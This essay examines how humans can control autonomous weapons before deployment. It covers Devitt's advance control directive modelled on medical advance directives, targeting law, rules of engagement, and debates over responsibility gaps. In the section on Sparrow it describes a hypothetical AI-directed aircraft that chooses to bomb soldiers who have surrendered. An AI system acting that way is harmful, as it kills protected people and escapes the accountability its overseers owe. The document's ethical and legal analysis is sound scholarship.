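# Human control of autonomous weapons exercised before deployment: advance directives, rules of engagement and moral contingencies

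## What it means to control a weapon before it is used

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes almost word for word from the US Department of Defense. The philosopher Kate Devitt bases her proposal for commanding such weapons in advance on it in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, the system compares the readings with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike.

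A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A land mine does, and so does the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the Phalanx as the best-known example. The gun searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on them with no operator input during the engagement. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition if a person decides what it hits, and so does software that only recommends targets to a headquarters. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

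The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off a strike, or exactly where and when. With some of these weapons, a person can watch and intervene while they operate, which is real-time control. Where nobody can, any human control must come from choices made earlier, which is prior control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, draw much the same distinction between "direct" and "indirect" control, but their indirect control mostly concerns design and testing, while prior control also includes the instructions a commander gives for a single mission.

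### From design to strike

A loitering munition designed to attack air-defence radars is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a radar to hit.

The first human decisions come years before any mission. Engineers choose the sensors and decide what a target profile can express, testers find out how the weapon behaves, and government lawyers review whether armed forces could use it lawfully at all. Mission planning follows. In NATO's targeting procedure, as Sari describes it, staff propose candidate targets, gather intelligence on them, check them against the law and the force's own orders, rank those that remain and pass a list to the units that will attack. An autonomous weapon takes over only some of the last steps, such as matching an object to a profile, so the targets it selects depend heavily on choices people have already made.

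Then a commander authorises the mission and an operator activates the weapon. The weapon now runs through what soldiers call the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain", a series of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target (CNAS, 2021).

At the moment of authorisation, a person with the authority to do so commits the weapon to a mission within stated limits. At the moment of action, the weapon strikes. Suppose the commander authorises the munition at six in the morning, when the radar stands alone on a hill, and by eight the radar's crew has parked it beside a clinic. The facts that made the commander's decision a good one no longer hold. Control in advance is what people can do, before authorisation, about everything that may happen between authorisation and the strike.

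Even lawyers have not settled how wide the gap may be. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and that the user must judge by then whether every strike it might make, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. Sari replies that part of the duty to check a target remains until the system has found the actual object. He also cites a 2021 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that treated how long an advance assessment remains valid as an open question.

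### Four situations in which supervision fails

The obvious remedy is to keep a person watching. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the American categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in service in real time, that many of these weapons are fixed in place, and that forces mostly use them where no civilians are present. Mines are the major exception. The harm they caused led states to restrict them, and many states later banned anti-personnel mines.

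Devitt identifies three situations in which watching stops working, and lost communication makes a fourth.

An operator in charge of a swarm cannot supervise every system when many act at once, just as a teacher cannot see thirty children safely across thirty roads. Devitt suggests breaking the swarm's decisions down beforehand and running them in simulation, so that people can study the varied results and write guidance from them.

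A weapon may have to act faster than a human can react. A car's airbag inflates before the driver understands that there is a collision, so engineers decide in advance how hard the impact must be to trigger it. Missile defence works the same way. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy (replaced in 2023) allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not to select humans as targets. Training helps only up to a point. Devitt grants that soldiers can drill quick reactions, including ethical ones, but slow, reflective reasoning does not speed up with practice.

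A mission may be too slow to hold an operator's attention. An uncrewed submarine may cross deep water at a few knots with nothing to report, and Devitt cites research in which bored operators let their minds wander and miss things in plain view. A partial solution is to call the operator only when something happens. The Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, sails itself and switches to remote operation when it needs help to avoid a collision.

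An operator can direct a weapon after launch only while the communications link works. An enemy can jam radio signals, and seawater blocks most of them after a short distance. When the link may fail, instructions have to be given in advance, just as a parent about to board a long flight leaves the babysitter a note. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

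When contact is lost, it is clear that supervision has ended. In the other three cases, a person may still have a screen and a stop button but control very little. The American delegation to the Geneva talks on these weapons said, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the system recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". The fair comparison for control in advance is therefore with supervision by the tired or overloaded person who would actually be on duty, rather than by an ideal supervisor.

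### What people can settle in advance

The means of prior control are fairly few. In rough order of when people decide them:

- The choice of weapon. A commander who sends a munition that reacts only to radar emissions has ruled out most civilian objects before deciding anything else.
- The target profile, the description, in terms a sensor can detect, of what the weapon may attack. It might combine the shape, heat signature and speed of one type of armoured vehicle.
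- Limits of area, time and number, which together with the permitted types of target make up the mission parameters. The ICRC argues that nobody can judge all possible strikes in advance unless such limits keep the possibilities few, and Human Rights Watch (2026) has urged states to keep a draft provision under which only a human may change them.
- Rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where, against whom and how a force may use force.
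- Mission agreements, which set out explicitly what the operator delegates to the machine, what is forbidden, and when the machine must report or ask. Devitt's "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises beforehand what a system may do while no human can intervene, belongs to the same family.
- Pre-programmed responses, actions fixed in advance for a stated condition, such as flying home when contact is lost. Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should break off or seek the operator's input.

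All of these can serve two kinds of instruction. A pilot who fires a guided missile at one particular tank has chosen a specific target, and the missile's electronics guide it there. An operator who sends a weapon to destroy any tank of that type in a certain valley before noon has described a class, and the machine finds the members. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva expert group drew a similar distinction in September 2026, saying that a particular formation the attackers have themselves identified counts as a specific group of targets, but a category within which the system determines what to engage does not.

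When a commander specifies a class of targets instead of a particular object that someone has looked at, hitting the right target depends on how well the description separates what the commander means from what else might be there. The ICRC contrasts two cases. A weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one. A weapon set to strike the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The second description could be accurate in every detail and still pick out the wrong vehicle, because whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, and sensors can't tell that from the truck's appearance.

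### Law, orders and a disputed standard

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets the outer limits on all this. Three of its principles come up constantly:

- Distinction requires those who attack to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who have surrendered or whom wounds have left defenceless.
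- Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm that its planners should expect to civilians would be excessive beside the concrete military gain they anticipate. Both sides of that comparison depend on where and when the strike falls.
- Precautions in attack are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

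Rules of engagement are orders that a government or its high command issues for an operation, in NATO's case with the approval of the alliance's governing council. They pass down the chain of command, and lower commanders can usually tighten them but not loosen them on their own authority. The rules must stay within the law and are often stricter than it, for reasons of policy or diplomacy. For example, the law might allow a force to destroy a radar close to a border, while its rules of engagement require a general's approval first. Sari notes that NATO's targeting procedure checks separately whether a target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. Breaking these orders is a matter for military discipline, while a serious breach of the law can be a war crime. Armed forces also keep many of these rules secret, which Firlej and Taeihagh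 acknowledge as a limitation of their study, so outsiders rarely see how this layer of control works.

People disagree about whether "meaningful human control" requires more than obedience to law and orders. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, in a report on British policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, found two schools of thought. One treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. The other treats it as an additional requirement, so a weapon that lacked human control would be illegal even if it could satisfy every existing rule. Much of the case for the second view rests on the worry about an "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and no human is held responsible.

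Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful. The weapon is properly designed and tested, and the people using it are trained. None of these components requires anyone to be watching when the weapon strikes. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a fighter pilot has meaningful control over a missile fired, on sensor data alone, at an aircraft beyond visual range. But the second component becomes harder to satisfy as the gap between the operator's decision and the strike widens, because an operator who has described a class of targets may know a great deal about the weapon and almost nothing about the particular object it will hit.

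States have not agreed on the standard either. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that "control" suggests a machine needs constant human input. The Geneva drafts, written under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which delegates were still rewording in September 2026. Anews reported that the treaty's review conference that November extended the talks for two years without deciding whether their result will be binding.

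Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during those talks the chair asked delegations whether the drafts' phrase allows for control in a more indirect manner, before the system selects and engages a target. A treaty could define control to include this. The harder question, of fact as well as principle, is whether the choices people make before launch determine enough of what a weapon later does, in circumstances they will not witness, for them to have controlled it and to be accountable for the result.

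## The advance control directive: the proposal and its contents

Devitt turns this question into one about contracts. If a person settles a contract's terms in advance, can the contract still validly direct a machine's later actions when those actions may kill people? And can that person be the one responsible for the harm? A machine cannot be a party to a contract in the ordinary legal sense, so "contract" is best read here as an authorisation on stated terms, by which a named human accepts responsibility for what the machine does.

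Devitt opens with a demand from an advocate of banning autonomous weapons: whoever verifies targets and initiates lethal force must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. Devitt would meet this demand by moving the deliberation earlier, rather than slowing weapons down until a human can keep up. A commander who spends Monday afternoon thinking about a strike on Thursday has far more time than an operator who gets four seconds on the day. This works well for time and training but less well for verifying the target, which may not be there yet on Monday.

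### From control to command

Devitt suggests thinking about meaningful human *command* instead of trying to settle what meaningful human control requires. Command is the exercise of authority to put orders into effect, and it carries responsibility for the result but does not need constant direct control. She points out that people can feel responsible for things that happen long after they act, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. She also quotes a 2022 legal argument by Rain Liivoja and two colleagues that a device can remain under command even when its operator is far away in space and time, provided there is an "adequate connection" to an identifiable human who directs its activities and answers for its behaviour. The same lawyers found no conclusive answer in treaty law on how command applies to autonomous systems. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*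 (2024), which takes a psychological perspective, finds that the theory appears robust but that putting it into practice raises significant concerns.

Commanding people works partly because subordinates fill the gaps in their orders. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. The alternative was "mission orders", which state the aim and leave the method to the subordinate. She concludes that commanders and machines both need to be agile. Yet she also expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorised decision paths spelled out, which sounds more like the phased plan. An officer can tell a company what to achieve, but whoever writes a directive has to say what the machine should do in each case, which is a kind of control exercised early. Calling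 it command makes it clearer who is responsible, but doesn't reduce how much the planners have to foresee.

### The medical model

The advance control directive is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments a person wants or refuses, for a time when they can no longer decide. Advance care directives appeared in the 1970s so that patients could resist unwanted treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. The patient discusses their values, the likely course of the illness and the effects of each treatment with knowledgeable people, preferably more than once. The written directive then guides the doctors and the surrogate, a trusted person who decides on the patient's behalf.

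Devitt borrows mostly the procedure of medical advance directives. Misleading or incomplete information undermines a medical directive even if it is signed, and a directive that follows sustained conversations with an expert team carries more legal weight than one that rests on a single conversation. Similarly, she argues, a commander who saw only the facts that suited somebody's agenda did not decide freely enough to bear moral responsibility. After a bad strike, investigators can therefore check who advised the commander and what the commander knew when signing.

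She also takes a warning from medicine, where directives have often failed to bring about what patients wanted, partly because illness changes quickly and no conversation covers every way it might develop. She replies that machines are easier to plan for, because people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions and it will not reconsider the agreement as a patient might. This is true, but restricting the machine does not restrict the enemy, the weather or the movements of civilians, which, like an illness, can change in ways the directive does not cover.

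### Planning at human speed

Advance control planning is the work that leads up to a directive. Its central idea is to simulate missions at a speed people can follow. Planners slow down a cyber countermeasure so that they can examine each decision and the probabilities behind it. They speed up a long undersea surveillance mission to shorten the periods when nothing happens and see the moments when the vehicle acts. In both cases, they judge the system's behaviour against the mission's objectives, the law and their own sense of what is right.

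Devitt proposes a team made up of the commander, legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists, technology experts and people with operational experience. They would build a digital model of the battlespace, run the weapon through scenarios in it, and record their conclusions as options for the machine and trigger conditions that must be met before it takes one of those options. For the radar-hunting munition described earlier, a trigger condition might allow an attack only if a signal matches the target profile, comes from inside the permitted area and has lasted thirty seconds, and require the munition to go back to searching if the signal stops.

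The team also has to decide what the machine will not do. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel passing near a stranded boat that carries Australian citizens, and asks whether it should help them if doing so would reveal its position. If nobody raises the question during planning, the vessel will presumably sail on. Devitt wants commanders to take responsibility for omissions as well as acts.

All this depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real battlefield. A sensor on a ground vehicle may report 95 per cent confidence that the object in front of it is an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the sensor's data fit a trained model, and it is trustworthy only in conditions like those of the training. An enemy could produce the same figure by setting up cardboard cut-outs of wheels where there is no truck.

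Devitt therefore wants planners to feed bad information into the simulation on purpose. She describes a plug-in for AFSIM, an existing wargaming framework, that lets analysts add errors to a sensor's bearings, drop data packets or delay messages. Subordinates who receive the flawed information then carry out orders in ways the commander did not intend, and planners can see how this happens. The plug-in still needed development before anyone could formally verify it, and she presents it only as a sign that the right kind of tool is possible. She expects the first directive for any weapon to be laborious, but later ones could draw on a library of earlier documents and test results.

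### What moves into planning and what the machine keeps

To show how much of command would change, Devitt goes through eight functions that the military historian Martin van Creveld listed in 1985. Commanders collect information, find means to store and display it, assess the situation, analyse objectives and the means to reach them, decide, plan, issue orders and check that the recipients have understood them, and monitor what follows. For each function she separates the work that people do in planning from the work the machine does on the mission. Here are three of them:

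| Function of command | What people do in planning | What the machine does on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | Assess simulated scenarios at different speeds and set the parameters for decisions | Compares sensor data with the scenarios in the directive |
| Making a decision | Make decisions in the simulated scenarios and fix options and trigger conditions | Decides in accordance with the directive, allowing for changes such as an unexpected loss of fuel |
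| Monitoring execution | Watch simulated missions and adjust the machine's parameters | Records its actions and supplies the record to the commander when communications resume |

A staff officer assessing a situation tries to work out what is going on, whereas the machine has the narrower job of matching sensor data against descriptions the planners wrote. It can do that well only if those descriptions are close to what is there. Under Devitt's scheme, the machine should also identify differences between what it finds and the directive's baseline data, for example about the enemy or the terrain, which could serve as an alarm. But someone has to decide beforehand how large a difference should stop the mission, because the weapon would be useless if every minor difference, such as an unexpected cloud, set off the alarm.

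Monitoring changes even more. In van Creveld's scheme, it lets the commander see that an attack is going wrong and restart the process with new orders. With a weapon that is out of contact, the commander gets the record only after the mission, when it is too late to correct anything. The record can still improve the next directive and help an investigation.

### The nine headings of a directive

Devitt lists nine indicative contents and leaves the specifics to each state:

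1. A general description of the capability, such as its range, speed, fuel, sensors, communications, vulnerabilities and back-up systems.
2. Assurances about the operational context, including terrain, weather and the team the system needs around it.
3. The mission types and parameters that the directive authorises.
4. Governance frameworks, including legal obligations.
5. The commander's goals, risk preferences, values and direction.
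6. Lines of responsibility, which separate the functions that the manufacturer designed from the behaviours that the commander authorised, and which may give subordinates near the machine a duty to watch it and step in.
7. Safety processes and procedures.
8. Requirements for managing and retrieving a damaged platform.
9. Records of the machine's internal processes and its surroundings, for review after the action.

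Much of this could go in a technical manual or a safety file. The third heading matters most to anyone the weapon might hit, but it gives no guidance on how tight the mission parameters must be. A directive with all nine sections conscientiously completed could still authorise attacks on any vehicle in a populated district for a week.

The fifth heading is the strangest because it would let a commander's personal attitude to risk alter what the machine does. Devitt's example is a small drone sent close to the enemy to gather intelligence that may be worth the loss of the drone. That seems harmless, since the risk falls on equipment. But when the risk falls on civilians, two commanders with different values could sign different directives for the same mission, and the people living there would have no say in which one they got. Devitt defends individual judgement partly by arguing that the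 law requires commanders to determine for themselves what is proportionate, though she notes that courts have moved towards asking what a "reasonable military commander" would do. That standard presumably limits how much a commander's own attitude to risk can shape the directive.

The sixth heading is meant to address the accountability gap. If the weapon hits the wrong target, investigators can ask whether the fault lay in the manufacturer's design or the commander's authorisation. In practice the two will often overlap. For example, a commander might authorise attacks on a type of armoured vehicle, and the manufacturer's software might mistake a bulldozer for one. The manufacturer could say it had disclosed this weakness, while the commander could say nobody had reported bulldozers in the valley. A good directive would at least show what each of them knew.

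### Who commands, who signs and who must understand

Devitt calls the officer who directs machines in this way an "autonomy commander", and she expects the job to suit a different kind of person. She goes through the qualities that Clausewitz, the Prussian war theorist, looked for in a commander. Courage in the face of danger seems unnecessary, since the autonomy commander would not be in danger. Self-control and the energy to endure prolonged resistance matter less. The courage to accept responsibility remains critical, as does judgement amid confusion and misinformation. She adds openness to experts from other disciplines and patience for many hours of simulation.

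The job also takes specialised abilities. An autonomy commander must be able to:

- reason through complex hypothetical scenarios
- know the machine's capabilities, including its logic and the conditions under which it halts
- convey intent to the machine and interpret its reports, including its measures of confidence
- follow chains of cause and effect that run through both people and machines
- reason with probabilities

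Commanders may need the most practice with probability. Devitt cites research suggesting that people may take longer to decide when given uncertain estimates of risk, because they dislike ambiguity, but that training with such estimates without time pressure can help them decide faster later. Each state would choose how much training to require. Devitt proposes assessing commanders in training and in reviews of real operations, and benchmarking them against tests if suitable ones can be developed.

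The officer who prepares and signs a directive must know the system intimately. Devitt leaves open whether this officer would also command in the field. She suggests that, as a general rule, the commander above that officer must understand the directive of every autonomous capability under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its deployment. Senior leaders would work from a summary of the key decision points and mission parameters, so the people with the most responsibility would know the least detail. This is also true in ordinary wars, but there a general can count on someone lower in the chain of command to notice when an order no longer makes sense.

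Devitt also asks why the planning team should not share the responsibility. She compares war with self-driving cars, for which proposed Australian legislation would make the company behind the software liable while the automation is driving. She thinks war is different because the use of force is a political act and other states must be able to trace it to particular people.

A signature alone can't create that link. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can stipulate that a person is in control just to have someone to hold accountable. The person must be in control by some independent standard. An officer who signs two hundred pages written by specialists, with no time to read them and no power to change them, does not meet that standard. Devitt calls people in this position "cooked apples",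 sane and well-meaning soldiers whose role in a decision system has shrunk so far that they are no longer really responsible for what it does.

Abbink and colleagues also say that human control should keep people in a position to prevent harmful mistakes and give fair grounds for holding someone responsible afterwards. A directive is better suited to the second purpose. It can prevent mistakes that the planners foresaw, and broad limits on area and time will prevent some that they did not, but nobody is standing by to stop the rest.

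### The limits Devitt sets

Devitt offers a method for drawing up advance control directives. She does not set legal or ethical requirements, prohibitions or operational limits, and she does not evaluate the risks of any particular weapon. She argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should state the justification and open it to scrutiny. She also lists three less controversial uses: robots that go into tunnels to help rescue miners, smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and autonomous counter-cyber operations.

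The justification and the directive are hard to separate in this way. Whether it is right to send a munition into a valley depends on what it will do there, which the planners learn by running the scenarios for the directive. Devitt partly accepts this, since she expects planning to determine which actions are permitted and which are prohibited. So the planning would also help decide whether to use the weapon at all. Staff who have spent weeks preparing a directive may not be the best judges of that.

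Devitt also accepts that the contract may not constrain emergent behaviour, which arises when parts of a system, or several systems, interact in ways that nobody programmed. Every drone in a swarm might keep to its own terms while the swarm does something that no one authorised, so she wants planners to test what happens when systems overlap. People also cannot rely on a machine to detect that its own readings have become untrustworthy. She likens that task to the frame problem, a long-standing puzzle in cognitive science about how a reasoner works out which facts are relevant, and the puzzle may have no computable solution.

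### How far the medical analogy holds

A medical directive has authority because patients are deciding about their own bodies. If the decision turns out badly, the harm falls mainly on the person who accepted the risk. A commander's directive applies to strangers who did not sign it, probably do not know that it exists, and cannot revoke it. Consent provides most of the justification for a medical directive, but it cannot justify a commander's, which has to rest on other grounds, such as the laws of war and the reasons for this particular use of force. This does not defeat Devitt's proposal, because she requires the use of the weapon to be justified independently. But the medical analogy supports only her procedure for deciding carefully in advance, and not the commander's right to decide for other people.

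Devitt answers a related objection, that commanders may take the process less seriously than a patient would because signing does not put them at risk. She grants that they face less physical danger, but replies that they still risk moral and legal responsibility, as well as moral injury, the psychological harm that can follow when people feel they have taken part in something wrong. This is a fair point about motivation, since an officer who might face prosecution has a good reason to read the document before signing it. However, it does not address consent. A surgeon whose career would end if an operation failed would still need the patient's agreement. Devitt also hopes that directives will protect commanders from moral injury by keeping the machine's actions in line with their values. If they succeed, the risk of moral injury will give commanders less reason to be careful.

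The analogy is also strained when the instructions have to be carried out. A patient might refuse a ventilator with a terminal illness in mind and then arrive at the hospital with a treatable pneumonia. A surrogate who knows her can tell the doctors that she never meant to refuse one in this situation, whereas a machine just executes the instruction. Devitt counts the machine's inability to deviate as an advantage, and sometimes it will be, since surrogates can misremember or substitute their own wishes. But families and doctors need a surrogate most when something happens that the patient did not foresee when writing the directive. The nearest equivalent for a weapon is a general instruction to hold fire when its readings fit none of the scenarios. That works only if the misfit shows up in the readings, and it would not for the radar parked beside the clinic, which would still match the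 target profile perfectly.

Patients originally used advance directives to refuse treatment, so the documents mainly restrained what other people could do to them. A commander's directive permits the use of force, and a vague permission is more dangerous to bystanders than a vague refusal. Unlike a patient who loses the capacity to decide, a commander chooses to send a weapon where nobody can reach it, and could often wait or use a different one. The directive should therefore explain why losing contact was acceptable.

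### Reception and related proposals

Devitt's chapter came out in 2024 in the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. As of October 2026, it appears to have no published reply. No armed force seems to have officially adopted the directive, though secrecy about military orders makes this hard to confirm. Devitt uses Australia's official System of Control for weapons as a case study because it lists many considerations that a directive could include, but she notes that Australia has not committed to the idea.

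Other writers have reached similar positions, apparently independently. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time a machine requests approval from its overseer for a strike, it is already far too late. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, proposes four principles for using lethal autonomous weapons: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. These clearly resemble Devitt's headings, though Deveraux's framework is not based on a medical model.

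Wood (2026) goes furthest, arguing that limits set beforehand can be meaningful human control in the full sense, so there is no need to settle for command rather than control. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Humans, he holds, need to be only in the first. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the weapon was still under control, just as a grenade is when a soldier throws it into a building knowing there might be civilians inside.

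Wood's account can make control look too easy to achieve, because under it even someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is merely exercising it with gross negligence. Few people who ask for meaningful human control of weapons would be satisfied with that. But for autonomous systems, Wood also requires the person who deploys the machine to know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and to know how to narrow the possible outcomes. Devitt's planning should give a commander much the same knowledge. Wood also rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, since a weapon that changes its own behaviour after launch may no longer be the one the commander tested and authorised.

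## Whether a person can answer for a decision carried out later

Philosophers usually hold people responsible only if they acted freely, knew enough about what they were doing, and could act as they intended. Devitt applies all three conditions to commanders, so a commander is not responsible if they were coerced, could not have foreseen the outcome, or could do nothing about it.

The delay between authorisation and strike does little to reduce a commander's freedom, since planning ahead spares the commander the pressure of battle. Devitt worries more about subtle interference, such as software that makes one option look like the only sensible one. Kant's standard of autonomy requires a will unmoved by fear or desire, which may be too much to expect of anyone in a war. John Stuart Mill's standard is easier to meet because people may take advice, and even let others persuade them, as long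 as they weigh the reasons themselves. By Mill's standard, a commander can rely on lawyers and simulation experts and still decide freely.

The commander may know the weapon thoroughly, and the valley as it was at the time of signing, but cannot know which object the weapon will find there. In place of that knowledge, Devitt proposes "advance situational awareness", which means imagining future scenarios in enough detail to be responsible for them when they happen.

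The main difficulty is the ability to act, which Devitt describes as the capacity to act *during* events that involve ethical risk. Commanders write advance directives for times when they will not have that capacity. Either their responsibility ends when the weapon is launched, or their earlier ability to choose has to substitute for the ability to act later.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the best-known argument that nobody can answer for what some autonomous weapons do. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine makes no mistake. It has full knowledge of the situation and reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. His argument that there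 is nobody to charge runs roughly as follows:

1. A means of war is permissible only if someone can normally be responsible, morally and legally, for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limitations, or if they could neither predict nor control what it chose.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
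4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that we owe even our enemies someone who will accept responsibility for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without culprits. He allows for accidents, so a weapon breaks the rule only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

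The premise about the commander matters most for control in advance. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery takes the risk that shells will land off target, and remains responsible when they do. He thinks the comparison with artillery might be close enough if autonomy meant only that a weapon was somewhat unpredictable. But his argument applies only to machines whose own "desires", "beliefs" and "values" shape their choices, and which revise them as they learn. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but are too young to bear the responsibility themselves.

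A munition that homes in on radar signals has no values to revise. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so on his account the officer who sends one can answer for it.

His remarks on mines complicate this. He writes that when armies use anti-personnel mines, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Mines are very simple weapons, so the problem can't be their sophistication. Unlike a gunner, who aims at something, a person who lays a mine leaves it for anyone who comes along. A directive that authorises attacks on a class of targets falls between the two, and gets closer to the gunner's case as the class, area and time period get narrower.

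### How much a commander controls

Several writers reply by trying to find someone who can take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. The earlier objection by Abbink and colleagues, that nobody can create control by stipulation, applies to this proposal. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, turns to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. He would attribute a weapon's actions to its creators and to their civilian and military superiors.

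Others argue that the commander had control all along. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the commander chose whether to activate the weapon, and nothing would have happened without that choice. This is true, but it is a very weak test of control. Sparrow compares programmers to parents whose children have left home, and by this test those parents would control everything their children do, since none of it would have happened without them.

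The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote this definition in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether anyone in the region faces the risk of attack, but not whether the weapon hits one particular tank, because in a very similar situation it might have hit another tank or none.

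Himmelreich compares deploying an autonomous weapon to switching on a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. He also imagines a rescue leader who sends rangers up a mountain for an injured climber, knowing the danger. If the climber and a ranger die, the leader has to answer for taking the risk, even if it was worth taking.

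Himmelreich is right that not choosing the victim is no excuse. But a commander who controls only whether something may be attacked has very little control, no more than someone who lets a tiger out of a zoo. The commander has more control when the range of possible outcomes is small. If a directive permits attacks only on one type of radar, inside one small area, before noon, and the weapon reliably keeps to those limits, the commander has narrowed the outcomes to two: either such a radar is hit or nothing is. On Himmelreich's account, then, the mission parameters largely determine how much a commander controls.

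Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the commander must also be confident that the battlefield resembles what the planners expected, and that this confidence drops in cluttered, fast-changing places. After a disaster, the commander could plausibly blame a bizarre perceptual error or an unexpected enemy action. The engineers, testers and weapons reviewers could make similar claims, and a criminal court needs proof of intent or knowledge to convict. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that state compensation would not solve this, because it repairs a loss without condemning a crime. The responsibility gap they describe comes from ignorance rather than a machine's free choice, so it can arise even with quite simple weapons.

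Blame may be the wrong test of whether a person can answer for a decision carried out later. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They ask whether her instructions protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she checked and revised them often enough for the risks involved, rather than whether she foresaw or controlled that particular message. They argue that she must explain and justify herself even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. A commander who signs a directive could have the same obligation, which they call "strict moral answerability".

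But their method depends on repetition, because the research leader discovers what she forgot to write down by seeing the agent get it wrong. A commander can do this in simulation, but in the field the first mistake may kill someone. Baum and colleagues accept that if nobody can make a high-risk system open to this kind of oversight, the right response is to postpone using it.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four kinds of responsibility gap: one in which nobody is to blame, two (moral and public accountability) in which nobody can explain why the harm happened, and one in which nobody was in a position to prevent it. A good directive can do much to close the two accountability gaps because it records the reasons for the decision. It may or may not settle who is to blame, and it leaves the prevention gap open once the weapon is out of contact.

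### Tracking, tracing and a 48-hour delay

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control can support responsibility. They adapt a theory of free will according to which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. If a weapon counts as part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, two conditions follow, both of which they consider necessary for meaningful human control.

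*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it, and would respond differently if those reasons or facts changed. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, the system must hold back when children are there, and must not hold back merely because of something that often accompanies children. One image classifier relied on such an association. It separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

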